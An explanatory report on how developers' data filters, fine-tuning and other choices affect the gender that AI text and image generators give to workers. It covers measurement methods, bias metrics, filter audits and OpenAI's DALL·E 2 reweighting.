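# How developers' choices shape the gender of workers in AI-generated text and images

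## How the gender of a generated worker is measured

Generative AI models produce text or images in response to a written request, or prompt. Many prompts identify a person only by occupation, such as a request for a story about an engineer or a picture of a nurse. The model usually has to add details the prompt leaves out, such as names and pronouns in a story or a face in a picture, and these details present the worker as a woman or a man. A model's occupational portrayal of a job is the gender and traits it gives a worker when the prompt names only the job. Portrayals differ widely between models, and even between versions of one model. A good part of the difference comes from choices developers made, often for reasons other than gender.

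### Where developers choose

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, the corpus. They choose the sources and apply corpus filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove documents, sentences or images before training. The resulting *base model* learns to continue text with whatever mix of female engineers and male nurses remains in the corpus. Image generators learn in a similar way from pictures paired with captions.

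A base model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on example requests and answers, which is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The set of examples is small compared with the corpus, but the model learns from it what an answer looks like, including who tends to appear in one.

Preference training usually follows. Developers collect pairs of answers, judge which answer in each pair is better, and adjust the model to favour the better kind. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). If the judges happen to prefer stories about women scientists, the model can start to portray more scientists as women, even if nobody wrote a rule about gender.

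Developers can add product rules to a finished model without retraining it. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, and prompt rewriting changes or expands the request before it reaches an image generator. Either can mention gender explicitly.

Decoding settings are the rules for picking each output token from the model's probabilities. Temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities, top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. At a temperature near zero, a model that gives "she" a 70% chance and "he" a 30% chance will write "she" almost every time.

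Outsiders can normally test only the finished product. The Allen Institute for AI, however, publishes the training data for its OLMo language models and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage of training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, used four successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 to see at which stage the portrayals of workers change.

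### The basic test

Researchers usually write a request that names a job and leaves gender open, send it many times, and count the women and men in the results. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to write the opening of a story whose main character had a given job, and to give that character's full name. Each model wrote 75 openings for each of 106 jobs, or 7,950 in total, each in a fresh conversation so that no story could influence the next. For images, Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 20 pictures for every combination of 20 jobs, five phrasings and four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

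Repeating the prompt matters because a single output can't get a worker's gender wrong. As Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should Be Generated?*, an invented surgeon has no true gender, so only the distribution over many surgeons can be criticized. Estimating that distribution also takes many outputs. Gupta and Brown's 100 images per job and model give a margin of error of about 9.8 percentage points either way when the true share is near half, and 75 stories give about 11 by the same formula.

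The wording of the prompt also affects the result. Across Gupta and Brown's five gender-neutral phrasings, the male percentage for a job had an average standard deviation of 9.6 points in the oldest generator and 13.3 in the newest. Prompts can also differ between a base model and its tuned versions. A base model cannot follow an instruction, so Gadhia and colleagues gave theirs the opening of a first-person description to continue, while the later checkpoints received an ordinary request. Some of the gap between the base model and the later checkpoints may therefore come from the prompt, which is less of a concern when comparing the tuned checkpoints with each other.

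The best-known early result comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The researchers used the model's next-word probabilities directly instead of sampling text. They gave it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations, and compared the probability that the next word was male ("man", "male") with the probability that it was female. Male words were more probable for 83% of the occupations, including legislator, banker, mason and sheriff. Female words were more probable for midwife, nurse, receptionist and housekeeper. The average of log(P(female)/P(male)) across occupations was −1.11. If the logarithm is natural, a female word was about a third as probable as a male one in a typical job. Adding "competent" before the job title lowered the average to −2.14, a ratio of about 1 to 8.5, while adding "incompetent" barely changed it, to −1.15.

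Two years later, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reported −0.77 on the same test for a larger model, a weaker lean in the same direction. Both results describe models before any instruction tuning, so they are a useful baseline for judging the effects of later stages. The 83% is a share of jobs, so a job that leans only slightly male counts as much as one whose worker is male nearly every time.

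### Three yardsticks

Whether a model generates too many or too few women depends on the baseline used for comparison. Zheng and colleagues asked each of six current models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to create a chief executive in the United States 30 times. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women held 33.0% of US chief executive jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and make up 49.8% of US residents. All six models exceed both figures, but a model that generated 40% women would have too many compared with the share of jobs and too few compared with the share of residents.

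Workforce shares are the most common benchmark. Using them as a target assumes that a model's imaginary workers should resemble real ones. The argument for doing so is that the shares are measured, not chosen by the evaluator, and that readers who take the outputs as a picture of the world get an accurate one. The argument against is that a workforce results from schooling, entry barriers, personnel practices and discrimination. Zheng and colleagues argue that an accurate record of that result does not show that fiction should reproduce it. They would accept workforce shares where fidelity is the declared purpose, as in a labour-market simulation or a historical reconstruction, and ask for a separate argument everywhere else. That seems right, and it fits the practice of Gadhia and colleagues, who treat the shares as a reference point and say explicitly that models need not match them.

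Official employment figures also have practical faults as a benchmark. Job titles in prompts do not match official categories. "Cleaner" could mean janitors, who are about 29% women, or housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89% women; Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. "Scientist" covers both physicists, at around 20%, and psychologists, at around 75%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no share for small occupations such as legislators, mathematicians and economists, and its figures for slightly larger ones can change sharply. Gupta and Brown used 34% for judges, from the 2023 averages, whereas the Bureau's 2025 figure for judges, magistrates and other judicial workers is 50.5%, in a category of only 57,000 people. Survey noise or differences in how categories were matched probably explain more of that gap than any real change in the share of judges who are women.

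Human stereotype ratings record what people expect. Most studies use a set from 2003 in which participants rated occupations from 1 (female) to 7 (male). Chen and colleagues turn a rating into a male percentage with

$$\text{male association} = \frac{\text{rating} - 1}{6} \times 100\%,$$

so that a rating of 4 becomes 50%. As a target, this yardstick would assume that a model ought to confirm its readers' expectations, and hardly anyone defends that. Its value is diagnostic. If a model follows the ratings more closely than the workforce, it has probably absorbed the stereotype and not the labour market. Ratings also attach to everyday titles, such as "writer" and "author", which the official statistics merge. Against them, Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, warns that perceptions may have moved since 2003. The conversion is shaky as well, since a strong association with men is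 not the same thing as an estimate of how many men do the job.

Equal shares set the target at 50% for every job, on the assumption that an occupation should carry no information about gender. This target needs no workforce statistics, works in any country and doesn't reproduce past hiring patterns. But it can be unrealistic, since half of generated preschool and kindergarten teachers would be men even in a country where women hold 97.1% of those jobs. Bas notes that neutrality can give untruthful results, while statistical realism can perpetuate stereotypes. Zheng and colleagues also object that equal shares treat categories as equals when one might have wanted to treat people as equals. The target therefore depends on how many categories the evaluator uses, so women's share falls from a half to a third if a third gender category is added.

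Zheng and colleagues prefer to use each group's share of residents. That choice matters a great deal for race or religion but hardly matters for gender, because 49.8% and 50% are too close to tell apart in any sample of realistic size.

*Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) calls equal shares "equalized generative odds" and reproducing the proportions of a chosen population "matching generative odds". *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) leaves the choice of target to the user. The user declares a uniform, statistical or custom target, and the image system reports how far its output strayed from it.

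### The formulas

Suppose a model produces $W_i$ women and $M_i$ men for job $i$. The female share is

$$f_i = \frac{W_i}{W_i + M_i}.$$

Outputs that show neither are outside the fraction. The male proportion is $m_i = 1 - f_i$.

Two different things can be true of a set of female shares. The level is how many women appear across all jobs, and the ranking is the order of jobs from most male to most female. Average male proportion deviation, which Chen and colleagues use, measures level against a yardstick over $N$ jobs:

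$$\text{AMPD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(m_i^{\text{model}} - m_i^{\text{yardstick}}\right).$$

A value of −0.20 means that men appear, on average, 20 percentage points less often than in the yardstick. The average includes both positive and negative deviations, so too many women among lawyers can cancel out too few among plumbers.

Kendall's tau measures ranking. Take every pair of jobs and ask whether the model and the yardstick agree on which of the two is more female. With $C$ pairs in agreement, $D$ in disagreement and no ties,

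$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Five jobs make ten pairs, and swapping two neighbours reverses one of those pairs, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

The total variation distance between a model's gender distribution $P_i$ for a job and a reference distribution $Q_i$ is

$$\text{TVD}(P_i, Q_i) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|P_i(g) - Q_i(g)\right|,$$

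where $g$ runs over the genders. With two genders this is just the gap between the two female shares, without its sign. The average over jobs is the stereotypical association, or STA, score. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compute it with equal shares as the reference, so 0 means an even split in every job and 0.5 means that every job is entirely one gender.

The odds ratio compares two conditions, such as a model before and after a training stage. The odds of a woman are $f/(1-f)$, and if the share goes from $f$ to $f'$,

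$$\text{OR} = \frac{f'/(1-f')}{f/(1-f)}.$$

Gadhia and colleagues estimate their odds ratios with a logistic regression that controls for occupation, education and temperature. The regression fits one ratio per training stage across all fifteen jobs, so it gives each stage's average effect and cannot show whether the effect was weaker in some jobs.

Five invented jobs show how the measures can give different results. Their female shares are 3, 17, 41, 73 and 87%, and a change in training triples the odds that a worker in each job is a woman.

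| Job | Share before | Odds before | Odds after | Share after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 0.03 | 0.09 | 8.5% | 5.5 |
| B | 17% | 0.20 | 0.61 | 38.1% | 21.1 |
| C | 41% | 0.69 | 2.08 | 67.6% | 26.6 |
| D | 73% | 2.70 | 8.11 | 89.0% | 16.0 |
| E | 87% | 6.69 | 20.08 | 95.3% | 8.3 |

The mean share of women rises from 44.2% to 59.7%, about 15 points, and AMPD against any fixed benchmark falls by the same amount. Multiplying every job's odds by the same number cannot change the order of the jobs, so the ranking and its Kendall's tau against any other ranking stay the same. A model can therefore show many more women while keeping the jobs in the same stereotyped order, the pattern that the title *More Women, Same Stereotypes* refers to.

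In the last column, job A gains 5.5 points and job C gains 26.6, though both received the same push. So when a study reports that heavily male jobs changed least in percentage points, that alone doesn't show that they were harder to change.

The STA score rises only from 0.30 to 0.31, because jobs A and B moved towards an even split while the other three moved away from it. In real data, Thaler and colleagues similarly report a score of 0.25 both for OLMo's corpus, where only 28 of 220 jobs lean female, and for a tuned OLMo model that over-represents women in most jobs. The score alone therefore doesn't show that training changed the gender balance.

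The choice of measure may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about whether models' output is closer to workforce statistics or to human ratings. Bas made five OpenAI models answer "male" or "female" for sentences about workers, compared whole probability distributions, and found all five closer to workforce statistics. Chen and colleagues compared rankings in stories and found the reverse. The studies also used different tasks, so neither result refutes the other.

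### Reading gender off an output

All of these formulas presuppose that someone, or some program, has sorted the outputs into women and men.

One way to measure a character's gender is to infer it from their name. Chen and colleagues ran each main character's name through a package that estimates the share of people with that name who are women, and dropped the few names with estimates between 0.49 and 0.51. On 3,000 stories that they labelled by hand, the method was right 98.77% of the time. Accuracy depends on the material. For real people, *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) cites overall error rates from 4.6% to 86% across tools that infer gender or race from names, and argues that nobody can know the error in a new setting without asking the people concerned. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) reports a 2023 comparison in which misclassification was 3.5 times more common for women than for men.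 Fictional characters are an easier case, since they have no identity beyond the page and models tend to give them familiar names. English names are also easier to classify. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), two name tools disagreed on 3.48% of English names and 13.16% of Persian ones.

Chen and colleagues rejected pronouns as evidence of a worker's gender. A "he" in a story about a nurse may be the patient, and a first-person story may contain no "he" or "she" for its hero. Thaler and colleagues do rely on a list of gendered words, but they keep only texts in which those words all indicate the same gender. This loses data, and may skew what remains if stories about some jobs have more characters than others.

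Text classifiers read the whole passage. Gadhia and colleagues had a second language model label each narrative male, female or none, and checked it on 9,600 narratives whose prompts had stated the gender. The label matched the stated gender in 90.5% of cases, was "none" in 4.0% and was the other gender in 5.5%. Counting pronouns would have failed on the 15.9% of those narratives that were in the first person with no gendered pronouns. If the classifier's mistakes fell evenly on both genders, they would barely change female shares near 50% but would matter at the extremes. A job with a true female share of 3% would be measured as about 8.4%, nearly the same rise as job A had when its odds were tripled.

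For images, researchers use face classifiers. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, which labeled every picture "Man" or "Woman", and one of them checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with 48 of the labels. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could be between about 86% and 99%. DeepFace was also trained mainly on photographs of real people, and it classifies apparent gender, the only kind a generated face has. Gupta and Brown acknowledge most of these limitations but argue that only an implausibly large and one-sided error could produce their main result, 76.4% men across 8,000 images. That argument is convincing for the overall figure but weaker for individual jobs close to an even split.

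Nearly all these counts have two categories, mostly for practical reasons. The official workforce statistics report women and men, so Gadhia and colleagues use the same categories to make the comparison. Word lists need terms that clearly indicate one gender. The GPT-3 researchers left "they" out of their counts of descriptive words because a singular "they" is hard to tell from a plural one. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022), however, has a third category for words such as "they", "them" and "nonbinary".

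The binary leaves some people out, and it can also distort the figures for women and men. Female share ignores every output with neutral wording, which gives the character no gender. A model that wrote "they" for nine engineers in ten and "she" for the tenth would have a female share of 100%. Zheng and colleagues guard against this by reporting, next to each composition, the fraction of outputs they could assign to a category.

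## Filters that remove text before training

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, an organization that publishes snapshots of the public web. Developers remove a large part of this text before training, mostly to get rid of pornography, abuse and badly written pages. They rarely have gender in mind, but a filter that removes text about women more often than text about men lowers women's share of the training text. Filters can also change which working women the remaining text describes.

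### How a filter decides

A word blocklist is the simplest filter. A program compares each word of a document with a list of banned words and deletes the document if it finds a match. The program ignores context, so a banned word counts the same on a clinic's advice page as on a pornographic site.

A toxicity classifier is a small model trained on examples, often online comments, that people have labelled toxic or harmless. It gives each new sentence or document a score, usually a probability between 0 and 1, and the developer removes whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless text. Anthropic describes using the same method to remove dangerous knowledge from a pretraining dataset, scoring every document for harmfulness and tuning the threshold to balance safety against usefulness.

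A quality classifier scores web pages by how closely they resemble a reference collection that the developer has chosen as examples of good text, such as Wikipedia articles or the web pages that Reddit users linked to. Random web pages serve as the bad examples, and the classifier learns which words tell the two apart. Some developers delete every page that scores below a cutoff, while others, including OpenAI for GPT-3, sample pages so that high-scoring ones are more likely to stay. Nobody judges whether an individual page is well written. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that the quality classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, would reverse its decision on about 7% of the documents tested and let in pages it would otherwise have excluded.

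### The C4 word list

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was the first detailed audit of a blocklist. It examined C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and used to train the T5 language model. The Google researchers had removed every page containing a word from a list originally used to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without this filter and found that it cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, as expected, since longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

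Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identity terms they searched for, those for sexual orientations were most strongly associated with deletion. Most documents in a sample of 50 deleted ones that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual, but 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones were neither.

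The audit also estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These rates may be inaccurate because they depend on a dialect classifier built from tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of African American Language check C4 texts that the classifier had assigned to that dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 44.7% of texts assigned with a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and in 23.0% of those assigned with a probability above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the difference than for its size, since Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer language, toxicity and quality filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American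 Language than White Mainstream English.

### Removal rates for women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier provide the most direct evidence on gender in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2026). They ran seven filters on the same text and counted the people each one removed. The text came from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, from which they drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each. A program found people's names, matched them to Wikipedia titles, and looked up each person's gender, origin and occupation in a dataset of 10.8 million people that they had built mainly from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. An average sample contained 128,025 mentions: 85,276 of Western men, 22,185 of Western women, 15,272 of post-colonial men and 5,292 of post-colonial women. Their label "post-colonial" covers people with origins in formerly colonized countries, including minorities in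 Western countries such as African Americans.

The study tested two word lists, the one from C4 (which it traces to the company Shutterstock) and a list of slurs from the Hatebase project. It also tested three toxicity classifiers. Two of them, Google's Perspective API and the open-source profanity-check, removed sentences that scored 0.8 or more. The third was the FastText model that the Allen Institute for AI used to clean Dolma, its training corpus. For quality filtering, the study trained two classifiers, each on 50,000 good and 50,000 random documents. One used Wikipedia as its reference for good text, and the other used OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes.

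The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. The last column is women's share of the remaining Western mentions, calculated from the removal rates.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women | Women's share of Western mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 20.6% |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 20.3% |
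| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 20.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 20.6% |
| FastText | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 20.5% |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 20.5% |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 | 21.1% |
| Quality (linked pages) | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 | 23.9% |

If a filter removes a fraction $r_w$ of the mentions of women and $r_m$ of the mentions of men, it changes the odds that a remaining mention is of a woman by

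$$\text{OR} = \frac{1 - r_w}{1 - r_m}.$$

The Shutterstock list has an odds ratio of 0.958/0.977, or 0.98. It removes Western women at nearly twice the rate of Western men, but it removes so few of either that the balance hardly changes. The quality filter trained on linked pages has an odds ratio of 0.669/0.554, or 1.21, so it raises the share of women. Developers often combine filters. If these two acted independently, using both would leave about 23.5% women, more than in the unfiltered text.

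In Stranisci and Hardmeier's table, the five filters meant to reduce harm removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men in nine of ten comparisons between people of the same origin. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that this "always" happens, but Perspective removed 0.11% of mentions of both post-colonial women and post-colonial men. Its gap for Western people, 0.13% for women against 0.11% for men, amounts to about four mentions per sample. The claim also fails for Hatebase when the comparison crosses origins, since it removed mentions of post-colonial men (0.6%) more often than mentions of Western women (0.5%). The other three filters show a clear gap between women and men.

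The terms the filters matched help explain the differences. The five most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", so the list may have removed some text only because it mentioned a man named Dick. Hatebase's most frequent matches included "slave" and "blacks" but also "married to", a phrase one would expect in a biography. The toxicity classifiers also often disagreed with each other; profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged.

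The quality classifiers kept a larger share of the sentences that a harm filter had flagged as toxic than of all sentences. The Wikipedia version kept more than 90% of flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences, and the linked-pages version kept 69.3% and 55%. The reason they removed less of the text about women is less clear. Western women in the samples were most often actors and singers, while Western men were most often writers and politicians, and classifiers trained on Wikipedia tend to give high scores to pages about film and music. That might explain the small effect of the Wikipedia version, but it does not obviously explain the larger effect of the linked-pages version.

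### Which working women disappear

For each group, Stranisci and Hardmeier also compared the five most common occupations in the samples with the five that appeared most often in sentences flagged by the harm filters. For Western men the two lists contain the same five jobs in a different order, and for post-colonial men they are nearly the same. For Western women, "pornographic actor" is first on the flagged list, although it is not among their five most common occupations. The flagged list also includes "film director" but not "singer" or "writer", which are both among the five most common. For post-colonial women, the flagged list has "model" in place of "politician".

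These lists rank jobs by the number of removals, so they do not show how likely a sentence about someone who works as a model is to be deleted. They indicate that the harm filters mostly remove mentions of women in sexual contexts. This may not be a loss, because an AI model trained on less pornography might describe working women in less sexual terms. But Stranisci and Hardmeier note that the same removals make particular groups of women scarcer in the corpus.

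The method counts only people with an entry in Wikidata, where men outnumber women. It misses an unnamed nurse in a news story or a "she" in a novel. The 20.6% is therefore women's share of mentions of notable people, not their share of all workers in web text. The harm filters in this test also removed single sentences, whereas the C4 rule deletes a whole document for one word and so must remove more.

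*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up audit, widened the search to words for gender identities. It found that the Shutterstock list of sexual words flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. The list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, 66.9% of those mentioning non-binary people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Three other filters flagged mentions of women and men at similar rates: Hatebase flagged 6.0% of each, the Dolma classifier 25.5% and 23.5%, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, almost none. The Dolma classifier flagged transgender and non-binary mentions slightly less often than the cisgender and male mentions used for comparison. The audit also tested three guardrails, models that screen a finished assistant's requests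 and answers, and all three flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

These percentages are far higher than the earlier ones because, according to the audit, they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. That description may be wrong, since the four rates for men add up to only 77%, and they would total at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged. The percentages are useful for comparing filters but are little help in estimating how much of the web a filter deletes.

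Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged, including a description of how to examine a wart, which the Dolma classifier had flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems gave different results, so the error rate on ordinary flagged text could well be lower.

### Jobs that quality filters remove

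Named people are mostly famous, so what people write about themselves is better evidence about ordinary workers. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and paired each about page with another page from the same site. A language model identified the roles that individual owners claimed, such as "I am a designer and mother", and 780 roles appeared at least 1,000 times. The researchers then scored the paired pages with ten quality and language filters.

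They simulated a lenient filter that removes the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and a strict one that keeps only the highest-scoring 10%. If a role's pages scored like everyone else's, both columns below would show about 10%.

| Reference text of the classifier | Removed by the lenient filter | Kept by the strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | home inspector 31%, realtor 26% | game developer 43%, data scientist 35%, software engineer 34% |
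| Wikipedia | wedding planner 21%, dental assistant 20%, "momma" 20% | soprano 33%, conductor 32%, composer 31% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | quilter 25%, home inspector 24%, crafter 24% | correspondent 32%, mayor 30%, historian 30% |

Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all the model-based quality filters, though the relationship was weak. In high-scoring roles, pages with more job-specific words scored higher, while in the lowest-scoring roles such words made no difference or lowered the score further. The filters can therefore remove the most detailed pages about a low-scoring job first.

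Lucy and colleagues did not measure gender. Several of the roles removed most, including dental assistant and "momma", are held mainly by women, while software and game development employ mostly men. Exceptions to this pattern include home inspectors, who are mostly men, and sopranos, who are women. A filter that deletes a fifth of dental assistants' pages regardless of the writer's gender leaves the female share for that job unchanged. It can still lower women's share of the whole corpus, and it leaves the model fewer first-hand accounts of the work. This is consistent with the finding that quality filters raise women's share of named people, because a page by a dental assistant and a news story about an actress are different kinds of text.

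### Models trained on filtered text

These audits all measure what filters remove from the corpus, but none trains a model on the remaining text and tests which gender it gives workers, such as a nurse in a story. OpenAI did compare filtered and unfiltered models for its image generator.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing how such filters affect the gender of workers in generated text. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, they compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data, including how strictly it was filtered for quality. They used two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which measure how often a model gives the stereotyped sentence in a pair a higher probability, so 50% means no preference. Keeping only the top 10% of documents according to one quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 percentage points for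 one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. It raised the StereoSet score for both, by 2.00 and 1.00 points.

Much of the filter's apparent effect could be chance, because the comparison used only one random seed per corpus. The researchers also tested ten smaller models trained on identical data with different seeds, and their CrowS-Pairs scores spanned 3.94 points, more than either effect of the filter. The overall scores also mix gender with race, religion and other categories. For gender alone, the clearest change came from excluding Reddit as a source, which moved scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks. None of these scores can be converted into a female share for an occupation.

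In the same study, one OLMo 2 model's preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. The model also tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence in a pair more strongly when the pair's stereotyped words occurred together more often in the corpus. A filter that changes those word patterns could therefore change the model, but a change as small as the one from 20.6% to 20.3% would be very hard to detect in generated stories. The FastText classifier lowered women's share by about 0.1 points, so it cannot be the main reason why so few jobs lean female in OLMo's corpus.

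In earlier experiments, researchers used a toxicity classifier to remove the most toxic documents from the training text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tested how well models trained this way could still predict text about different groups, using Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors, among other material. According to a survey of such work, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), filtering makes models less toxic but worse at recognizing toxicity, and it marginalizes minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. These results bear only indirectly on how models portray workers, because predicting a sentence about an actress is a different task from assigning a gender to an invented engineer.

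### What developers disclose

Outsiders can run such experiments only if they know which filters a developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and related datasets, and sorted the methods for keeping out harmful text into eight types. Besides using word lists and the two kinds of classifier, developers blocked whole websites, used only trusted sources such as Wikipedia and books, started from pages that people had linked to, or asked people to choose or write the material. The eighth type is little more than a reference to the company's safety policy. In its report on Gemini, for example, Google mentions safety filtering "based on our policies".

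Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of such filtering for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Google's report on Gemma mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" but gives no word list, threshold or removal rate. Developers disclosed the most around the time of C4, which is available both with and without its blocklist. The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few later developers that still publish enough for others to rerun the filters. The survey ends with models from late 2024. Anthropic has since described its harmfulness filter, but that description concerns dangerous capabilities and does not cover how the filter affects mentions of women and men.

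## Image filters and attempts to rebalance the data

In 2022 OpenAI described how it had cleaned the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2 and reported a comparison of a filtered and an unfiltered model. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison is unusually direct evidence that a filter can change who appears in images of a job.

### The DALL·E 2 filter

OpenAI wanted to keep sexual images and graphic violence out of a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. For each category, it wrote a definition, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier. It then had people label pictures the classifier had flagged, many of them harmless, and pictures that resembled examples the classifier tended to miss.

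OpenAI set strict thresholds because it would rather lose harmless pictures than let harmful ones through. A developer can always train a model on more data later but can hardly remove what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not break OpenAI's content policy.

To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model generated fewer explicit images, as intended, but it also generated men almost exclusively for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered model generated more men than women. OpenAI gave no counts, so the size of the change is unknown.

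OpenAI offered two explanations. Even if women and men were about equally common in the original data, more of the pictures of women may have been sexualized, so a perfectly accurate filter would still remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased by how OpenAI built them or defined the categories, and so flagged harmless pictures of women too often. OpenAI did not measure the two effects separately. Since most of the removed pictures were harmless, the classifiers' mistakes could well account for a good part of the loss.

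To see the effect on the whole dataset, OpenAI counted a handful of words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, the share of "woman" afterwards would be

$$\frac{0.86}{0.86 + 0.94} \approx 47.8\%.$$

That is an odds ratio of 0.86/0.94, or about 0.91. If 25% of the pictures for a job showed women, it would lower that share to 23.4%. A fall from 25% to, say, 3% would require an 11-fold drop in the odds, approximately. The average loss therefore can't explain the CEO result by itself. The filter may have removed far more women from pictures of executives than from other pictures, or the generator may have exaggerated a small difference in its data. OpenAI may also have looked at only a few images. The word counts don't show which explanation is right, because they aren't broken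 down by job, and a caption that names an executive may contain neither "woman" nor "man".

### Reweighting the remaining pictures

OpenAI kept the filter and changed how much each remaining picture counted in training. Its example was a dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and counting each dog picture twice restores the balance.

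With real pictures nobody knows in advance which kinds the filter has made scarcer, so OpenAI trained a second classifier to find out. It drew equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset, and the classifier had to estimate which dataset each picture came from. Let $p_u(x)$ be how common pictures like $x$ are in the unfiltered data and $p_f(x)$ how common they are in the filtered data. With equal numbers from both, Bayes' rule gives

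$$P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x) = \frac{p_u(x)}{p_u(x) + p_f(x)},$$

and the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)} = \frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}.$$

Multiplying $p_f(x)$ by this weight gives back $p_u(x)$, the original frequency. If the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of being from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the cat and dog example, dogs fall from 1/2 of the data to 1/3 and get a weight of 1.5. Cats rise from 1/2 to 2/3 and get a weight of 0.75, so a dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

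The method works only if the second classifier is fairly crude. If it could reproduce the filter exactly, it would identify every remaining picture as one the filter always keeps. Since the filter removed 5% of the data, each of those pictures would get the same weight of 0.95, and the reweighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers so that matching pairs end up close together. Such a classifier can detect that pictures of women have become scarcer without identifying which pictures the filter would remove.

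Reweighting uses the remaining pictures of women to make up for those the filter removed, although the two groups may differ. If the removed pictures were mostly sexualized, the reweighted data could contain a larger proportion of women in ordinary settings, including workplaces, than the unfiltered data.

After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had first shown the problem. OpenAI also repeated its word count, this time counting each caption in proportion to its picture's weight. It reported that the reductions for "man" and "woman" became 1% and −1%, compared with 14% and 6% before. The 14% was the reduction for "woman", so the earlier figures are in the opposite order, and it is unclear which word ended up slightly rarer and which slightly more common. The difference is small either way. If the two words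 had started out equally common, "woman" would end up as 49.5% or 50.5% of their combined uses.

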